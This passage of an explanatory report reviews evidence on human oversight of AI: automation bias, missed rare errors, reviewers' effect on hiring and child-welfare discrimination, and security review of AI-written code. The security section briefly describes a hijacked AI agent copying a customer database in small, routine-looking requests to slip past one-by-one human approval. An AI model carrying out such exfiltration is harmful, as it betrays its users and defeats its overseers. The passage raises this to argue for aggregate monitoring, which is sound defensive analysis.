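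If the plan included a reviewer, the agency would need evidence that the reviewer improved decisions. Green suggests experiments first with ordinary people, then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before voting.

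The best argument for institutional oversight is that it can stop a bad system before it harms anyone. An agency can also compare error rates between ethnic groups, and its leaders can't easily blame a junior employee for a system they publicly justified. But a majority may approve a system that treats a minority unfairly. Nor would this oversight cover a programmer who installs an agent on their own initiative.

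Automatic checks suit that programmer better. Software handles the routine approvals and leaves people the rare decisions that need them. Suppose an agent requests 200 approvals a day and its user has half an hour for them, or nine seconds each. If software settles 195 of them, the user has six minutes for each of the other five. Software also doesn't get bored, so it checks the last command as thoroughly as the first. Whether it catches more has to be measured, and Anthropic has compared people with an automatic check on this task.

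Mitchell and colleagues support a modest version, in which software verifies things that take no judgement and people review related actions together. Their own argument suggests that going further would leave users out of practice, since someone who sees only five unusual requests a day rarely handles ordinary ones, which is Bainbridge's irony again. And if the software wrongly allows a command, the user never sees it. Software that checks each application separately can miss discrimination just as a human reviewer can, so it would have to compare results across groups.

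Under mandatory testing, an organisation could rely on human reviewers only where tests had shown that they work. Walter proposed this for the AI Act while it was still a draft. Each high-risk use would need a test comparing the system's results with and without human review. A hospital, for example, could compare the mistakes in its software's diagnoses before and after doctors review them. Walter also proposed giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions, where possible, to see whether it helped them improve. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the final Act requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

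This proposal is attractive because it doesn't require a single verdict on human review. Reviewers might pass for X-rays and fail for bail decisions, and the law could treat the two differently. It is harder to decide what to do when reviewers fail. Walter says that organisations shouldn't then rely on human review and that the law should limit or prohibit it, but this leaves open whether the system may run without reviewers. According to a stricter opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for randomised trials, nobody should use a system in its current form if reviewers can't prevent its biases. Green would go further and let the public reject a system even if its reviewers passed every test.

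### The questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about questions of value that experiments can't settle, such as whether a rejected loan applicant deserves a hearing or whether the police should use facial recognition at all. But much of it depends on five questions that evidence can answer.

| Question | What would favour human review or principles | What would favour the critics or a replacement |
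| --- | --- | --- |
| Do reviewers notice errors? | They catch many wrong outputs and spoil few right ones in real work | They miss most errors, or their false alarms cancel the benefit, as Green expects |
| Do they reduce discrimination? | Differences between groups shrink after review | Differences persist or grow, which would strengthen Green's case for rejecting biased systems before use |
| Do they find security flaws? | They stop dangerous code and commands that software misses | Automatic checks catch more with no more false alarms |
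| Can they be made better? | Feedback, training or better working conditions produce lasting gains | Gains disappear outside the laboratory, or skills decline with use as Mitchell and colleagues fear |
| Do principles change conduct? | Teams with a guideline build fairer or safer systems than similar teams without one | Guidelines make no difference unless someone enforces them, as Mittelstadt and Hagendorff argue |

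The last result alone would not support Munn's whole argument, because he also claims that principles crowd out better work. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that organisations that spend less on principles spend more on work such as audits.

Reviewers might also stop dangerous commands but fail to reduce racial differences in error rates. A software company would then have a reason to keep its approval prompts, while a police force would have no reason to expect that having an officer check the results would make facial recognition fair. This finding would support Walter's proposal to test each use separately.

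## Whether reviewers notice when an AI system is wrong

People who review an AI system's output miss many of its errors, including some they would have caught working alone. They catch more when they have evidence the system didn't use and can check it quickly. Psychologists identified most of the reasons for this pattern before modern AI existed, in studies of pilots, radar operators and student volunteers.

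### Automation bias

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured both in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching for 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

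The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that conflicted with the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or about 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. The aid was right about 88 events, and on those it raised the number of correct responses from 72 to 83, which more than made up for the mistakes it caused. An employer who looked only at the total wouldn't see how rarely the students caught the aid's errors.

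When Skitka repeated the experiment with 144 students, pairs who shared the monitoring made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This suggests that rules that simply add another reviewer may not help, though the AI Act's rule on biometric matches at least requires the two people to check separately.

Pilots behave much like the students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the computer's message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

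*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with correct software support, with incorrect support and with none. In the simplest cases, the students overlooked 38% fewer prescribing errors with correct support than with none, and 33% more with incorrect support. They accepted about 66% of the false warnings, almost the same share as in Skitka's experiment.

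Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

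| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez warns against treating these as the rates in real clinics. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

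An AI system can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's NHS breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and only 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that there was no cancer. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

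### Fading attention and rare errors

Someone who monitors a system for hours may stop noticing problems even if they don't trust it. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

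In signal detection theory, a watcher may become less sensitive to signals (a lower d′) or more reluctant to report them. Many experiments point to reluctance, and the review concludes that people lose sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) describes recent doubts about even that exception and raises the possibility that people stop looking for a while. This is mildly encouraging for human review, since a person who has stopped looking can start again. In Mackworth's experiments, taking a break or getting feedback helped, but urging people to be attentive had no effect.

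Rare errors are easy to miss even on a short shift. Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Boredom may be part of the reason. After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

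Training doesn't prevent people from missing more targets when targets are rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography specialists on the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test where it was common. Airport security screeners show the same weakness, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn.

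As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer and therefore easier to miss. Suppose Wolfe's rates applied to a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs. The reviewer would miss 35 errors (7%) if 500 outputs were wrong, and 3 (30%) if 10 were wrong. The better system would still be much safer, but the reviewer would catch only 7 of its errors.

The same effect makes laboratory results hard to apply to real work. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received wrong suggestions 30% of the time. A reviewer who sees one wrong suggestion in a hundred has less reason to expect an error and may be worse at noticing one.

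### The first answer seen

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

This is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer seen and adjust too little. Nobody thought the wheel's number had anything to do with the United Nations, so anchoring could affect even a reviewer who distrusts AI. Most human review also encourages anchoring, because reviewers are given an existing answer to check.

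Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians were especially deferential when they saw a language model's explanation first. Otherwise, they tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it.

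### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse over months because they lack practice, as Bainbridge predicted. The most direct evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures in which 19 experienced doctors worked without the AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

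Sánchez searched for other direct studies of this kind, found none, and calls the result an early signal. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. If the doctors did lose skill, however, they would be less able to notice what the AI had missed.

### Doctors who had studied AI's weaknesses

An obvious remedy is to teach reviewers how AI goes wrong. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

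Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the result depends little on how good the model was.

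Three physicians who didn't know which doctors had received the flawed advice scored the answers. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the participants had chosen to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

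These averages understate the damage the errors did, because both groups had good advice on the other three cases. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If the two groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the doctors with flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the flawed ones. They were still right more often than not, though some may have avoided the errors by never opening ChatGPT's recommendation.

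Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not automation bias specifically. A doctor who reads a mistake in a textbook may also misdiagnose a patient. To isolate automation bias, a trial would need a control group that received the same wrong advice from a human colleague. If doctors resisted the colleague's mistakes more often than ChatGPT's, the difference would be due to automation bias.

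A group with no advice would also help. The trial's control group got good advice from ChatGPT, so part of the gap between the groups may be due to that advice helping the control group rather than the errors harming the other doctors.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants identified aircraft with a suggestion from an AI algorithm, an identically worded suggestion from a human analyst, or no suggestion. Sánchez reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

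That result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. It does little to support the case for human review, since the patient is still misdiagnosed even if the doctor would have believed a colleague too. But it matters for training, because reviewers may need practice in questioning any advice more than they need warnings about AI. The trial can't show whether the course in Pakistan helped, since every participant had taken it.

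### A faulty score in Pennsylvania

The best evidence that reviewers can notice errors comes from an accident in a real workplace. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare call workers software that rated the risk in most reports of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers decided which reports to investigate. If the risk that a child would have to leave home received a score of 18 or higher, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

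A glitch then gave the software some wrong inputs, often a zero where the county's records contained something else. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Green treats this study as an exception, and Walter treats it as proof that review can work.

The workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, a modest difference. Some investigations of mislabeled reports may have been justified, because the workers had to consider more than the score.

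The call workers did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those the software had underrated and 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers weren't just guessing.

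The workers did use the software, so they did not resist its errors simply by ignoring every score. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the county introduced the software to 71% afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had time to read those records and had learned to interpret them before the score existed. The researchers were studying past decisions, so they couldn't change one condition at a time to see which mattered. They also leave open whether workers hired after the software arrived would do as well.

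Even these workers apparently corrected individual cases without discovering the glitch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the software had displayed its inputs. They add that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

### Good results with an unknown catch rate

Radiologists can work well with AI even when no one knows whether they catch its errors. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Sánchez notes that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

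Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 80 of them. If the radiologists agree with every flag and find no other cancers, together they detect 80%. If the AI flags only 70, and the radiologists agree with those flags and find 10 of the 30 cancers it missed, together they still detect 80%, but the radiologists have caught a third of the AI's misses instead of none.

The trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, which is what matters most to patients, and the result is consistent with either explanation. To learn how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors, researchers would have to identify the scans the AI got wrong and count how many the radiologists corrected. A good combined result doesn't establish a high catch rate. Skitka's students did better with their computer aid than without it, even though they missed about 41% of the events it failed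 to announce.

### Experts and lay people

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI on their own. This is roughly what Green would expect. However, the experiments are several years old and used much weaker AI than today's.

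In his 2026 review, Sánchez finds that how much AI helps doctors varies by task. It helped in randomised trials of narrow visual work, such as finding cancers on scans or growths in the bowel. Only one randomised trial in the review tested open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained little from a model that scored much higher than they did, and the trial didn't measure why.

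Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on its participants. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online jobs, and gave them tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Those participants had no relevant knowledge and no stake in the answer, and they earned more by working fast. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker automation bias or none.

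This pattern is plausible, but it rests on a few studies that differ in other ways. Expertise alone isn't enough for reviewers to notice wrong advice. Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms and Qazi's doctors were diagnosing illnesses, yet wrong advice misled many of them. Neither group's decisions affected real patients, which may have made them less careful.

In real practice, clinicians seem to catch most errors of at least one kind. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and it led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. They did better than the volunteers in most laboratory experiments, but hardly well enough for a hospital to rely on their review alone.

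### When reviewers do notice

To notice when a system is wrong, reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the system, and they have to look at it. The call workers in Pennsylvania had the caller's account and the original records, and they evidently used them. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges but often followed the computer's advice anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

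The effort of checking may also explain why AI helped doctors read scans but not diagnose complex cases. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, reviewers should be better at catching factual errors than wrong forecasts.

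Reviewers also do better when they still feel responsible for the work. Among Skitka's students, those who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. This is only a correlation, but it fits the contrast between online workers with nothing at stake and call workers deciding whether a child is in danger.

None of this helps reviewers notice errors that show up only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. Outside researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

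## Whether human review reduces discrimination

Discrimination is often visible only across many cases. In some workplaces, human reviewers have narrowed the gaps between groups but not closed them. In experiments, however, reviewers have mostly followed a biased system's recommendations.

### Passing bias on and adding to it

A reviewer can pass on the system's bias. If software ranks women too low and a recruiter interviews whoever is at the top of the list, the women lose out just as they would have without the recruiter. Automation bias makes this more likely, but even a careful recruiter can miss the error, because a man the software wrongly ranked first is probably still a good candidate.

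A reviewer can also add bias by overriding the system selectively. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equally good qualifications apply for jobs, and the software recommends interviewing 50 of each. The recruiter then overrules it in 24 cases.

| Applicants | Recommended by the software | Rejections the recruiter reversed | Recommendations the recruiter reversed | Interviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
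| 100 men | 50 | 10 | 2 | 58 |
| 100 women | 50 | 2 | 10 | 42 |

A woman's chance of an interview is now 72% of a man's, although the software treated both groups alike. The recruiter changed 12 decisions about women and 12 about men, so a manager who only counted overrides would miss the disparity. Each override may also have a plausible reason, such as a gap in a CV that the recruiter forgives more readily in men.

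Overrides can also correct a biased system's recommendations. If the software had recommended 58 men and 42 women, the opposite pattern of overrides would have brought both groups to 50. Which group the overrides favor therefore matters more than how often a reviewer overrides the system.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both problems in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

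The researchers needed applicants whose performance they knew, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in the two countries do as many sums as possible in five minutes. Participants also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used each person's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91% to 85%. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

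That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told the professionals how their AI worked, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

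The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women. For nationality, the professionals favoured Germans without AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

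The professionals' personal preferences help to explain why a fair AI wasn't enough. Before choosing, they had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that people used fair recommendations to discriminate more precisely, as they had worried might happen. But the professionals did override the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, which is the selective overriding in the table above.

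Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another obstacle. They saw their job as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

The experiment gave participants a financial reason to go along with discrimination, since most would have earned more by always following either AI. They also couldn't phone an applicant or check a reference. Real recruiters have more information and a legal duty not to discriminate, but they seldom get an explicit warning that their software is biased. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient. It recommended monitoring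 the results continuously and showing reviewers data on their own decisions.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

An American experiment found that people can follow biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. Human review of AI hiring advice is common. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

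In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to hide the purpose of the study and catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants worked first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs.

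The table shows the results for high-status jobs. A participant "favoured" white candidates by choosing two of them and only one of the others.

| Simulated AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
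| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference on their own, but they copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said they accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". However, they still followed the AI 90% of the time when it recommended every white candidate and nobody else, which is a very obvious bias.

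The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor in some conditions, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. These tests, common in workplace bias training, measure how quickly someone links a racial group with an idea such as high status. Taking the test first appeared to increase selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

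The design probably exaggerates how readily recruiters follow AI. Because the candidates were equally good, participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, so even a slight influence could decide the choice. The professionals in Italy and Germany compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, which may be why they were harder to sway. But employers often have several good candidates for a job, and a biased tie-breaker that they apply thousands of times can exclude many people.

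### Recruiters at work

Real recruiters have done better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each search, software offered a list of 100 candidates from the company's database. The recruiter could use the list, search the database by hand, or do both.

Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. Under a common rule of thumb, based on guidelines from American employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable. In the 37,070 searches where recruiters looked at the software's list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates and 0.79 among the candidates recruiters contacted from it. Recruiters then found more candidates by hand, which brought the overall ratio to 0.85. When recruiters ignored the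 list, the ratio was 0.81.

The recruiters could not easily have been balancing men and women deliberately, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photographs.

The figures have two weaknesses. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the searches with and without it may have been for different kinds of job. This doesn't affect the improvement from 0.71 to 0.79, which comes from the same searches. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, including people unsuited to the job. A recruiter filling mostly engineering jobs would contact more men without treating any woman unfairly. Comparing candidates within job categories solves part of this, and men still had the advantage in 85% of the 87 categories.

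### Child-welfare workers and judges

The call workers in Allegheny County, who overruled many of their software's wrong scores, also avoided most of the software's racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. After the county supplied better data, the *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the results.

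| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Software alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers prevented most of the racial gap that the software would have added, but the gap remained almost the same as before they used it. They overruled the software in both directions for both races, which suggests that they weren't just trying to equalize the numbers. One worker read a family's criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The software counted criminal history, so if old convictions are more common in Black families'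 records, ignoring them would narrow the gap without anyone considering race.

The county never let the software decide alone, so how it compares with the workers depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. A cutoff of 15 produces nearly the largest gap of those they tried, but the workers' gap was smaller than the software's at every cutoff. A gap also doesn't prove discrimination, because children in one group may face greater danger on average. The software originally looked more accurate than the workers, but with the new data it looked slightly less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a firm conclusion about which is better.

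The software may also have reduced racial disparity in the workers' decisions in the same county. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the software was introduced, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child. Its introduction cut that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among reports with the highest scores, where investigation became the default. The study covers more years than Cheng and colleagues' and counts reports rather than children, which may explain why it found a larger improvement. Two of its three authors helped to develop the software.

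A randomised trial in Colorado found signs that social workers and a risk score each reduced disparities the other would have produced. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, gave teams of social workers the score for some families and withheld it for others, covering 4,681 children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child. With it, the rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, so this result is fragile. Automatically investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did. This result is again simulated, because state law ruled out testing the software alone.

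Cheng and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Albright of hearings where American judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether a defendant had to pay bail to leave jail. The judges overruled the recommendations in ways that made Black defendants more likely than white ones to face bail. The racial gap was larger than under the recommendations alone, and larger than before the judges had scores. The technology is now dated, and the evidence on judges remains thin. Grimon and Mills note that a later trial evaluated only one judge.

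As with other kinds of error, the reviewers who narrowed gaps had more to work with than the software's output. Recruiters could search the database themselves, and the Colorado teams discussed each report. Participants in the hiring experiments had only what was on the screen. But judges can see the defendant and question lawyers, so extra information doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. A reviewer can also use extra information to justify a preference.

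### Why one case at a time hides the pattern

In the University of Washington experiment, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. Because every such choice favoured one group, no single choice could reveal a bias. The researchers could see the bias only by adding up more than 1,500 choices.

Recruiters face the same difficulty. Suppose software recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. It rejects 60 of every 100 women, 10 more than if they had been men. One in six of the rejected women was therefore rejected because of her sex, but nothing in a woman's file shows a recruiter whether she is among them.

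Keeping a tally helps only if the recruiter sees enough people. With n men and n women, the uncertainty in the gap between their selection rates, p₁ and p₂, is

standard error = √(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n).

With 50 men and 50 women, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, as large as the bias, so even a recruiter who remembered every case couldn't tell the software's bias from chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the 10-point gap is clear. Twenty recruiters who each handle 50 men and 50 women could therefore show the bias only by pooling their results.

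Reviewers also get little feedback on their decisions. Police who make a wrongful arrest after a face recognition match may discover the mistake when they learn the suspect was elsewhere, but a recruiter who turns down the best candidate usually never finds out.

Reviewers may have no agreed right answer to check the AI's decision against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in a hiring case, the reviewer may not know what the unbiased result would have been, or whether to use the software company's definition of fairness or another one.

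A statistical audit avoids the problem of small numbers by using all the decisions. The auditor compares results for people in similar positions and checks whether the gap between groups is larger than chance would produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point bias above, the auditor would need almost 400 men and 400 women. A large employer has that many applicants, but a small one may need its software supplier to pool data from several customers.

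The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't consider it, but this also made bias harder to measure, so Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names. An employer could instead let auditors see the information but hide it from recruiters.

Auditing only the software would miss bias that reviewers add. The software used by the recruiter in the table at the start of this section recommended equal numbers of men and women, so it would pass the kind of check that New York City's bias-audit law requires. Auditors need to compare the recommendations with the final decisions to see where a gap came from. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend monitoring the results and the overrides.

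Auditors still have to decide which people to compare, and that choice can affect the size of the gap they find. Before Allegheny County adopted the software, the racial gap in investigations was 11 points overall, 6 points among reports with the same risk score, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. An audit also can't show which rejected applicant should have got the job, so it can't replace an appeal.

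### How much carries over to security

Reviewers' trouble with discrimination is a poor guide to how they will do with security, because a dangerous command is usually dangerous on its own, without comparison to other cases. Their successes in reducing discrimination don't transfer easily either. For example, a call worker who knows that an old conviction is irrelevant relies on an understanding of families, which doesn't help find a flaw in a login page.

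The tendency to follow recommendations is more likely to carry over to security review. If people follow hiring advice that they consider poor, some engineers will probably accept an AI system's assessment that its code is safe even when they doubt it, though none of these studies tested that.

Partial success is also less useful in security than in hiring. Recruiters who raise women's chances from 71% to 79% of men's have helped many women. But an attacker needs only one vulnerability, so a reviewer who finds eight out of ten still leaves the system open to attack.

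Some attacks resemble discrimination in that each step looks harmless. An attacker who controls an AI agent could have it copy a customer database a few records at a time, using requests like those the agent makes every day. A person approving the requests one by one might allow them all, but software that counted the records leaving the system could raise an alarm.

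## Whether reviewers find security flaws in AI-written code

Developers miss many security flaws in the code they review, but they find far more when told to look for them. The experiments that established this used human-written code. The volume of code that AI agents produce is a further problem, and in a sample of public projects, nearly half of the agents' changes were merged without a second person reviewing them.

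### Why a vulnerability is harder to see than a malfunction

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect first. The reviewer sees which lines were added or removed, comments on them, and approves the change or asks for corrections. Merging then makes the change part of the program.

People who use a program as intended are likely to notice a malfunction, but they may never run into a vulnerability. Suppose a program subtracts the days an employee requests from their remaining holiday. It works for a request of 5 days and passes every test that uses a sensible number, but an employee who requests −5 days gains five days. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so to find the flaw, the reviewer has to think of an input that the programmer didn't.

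### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

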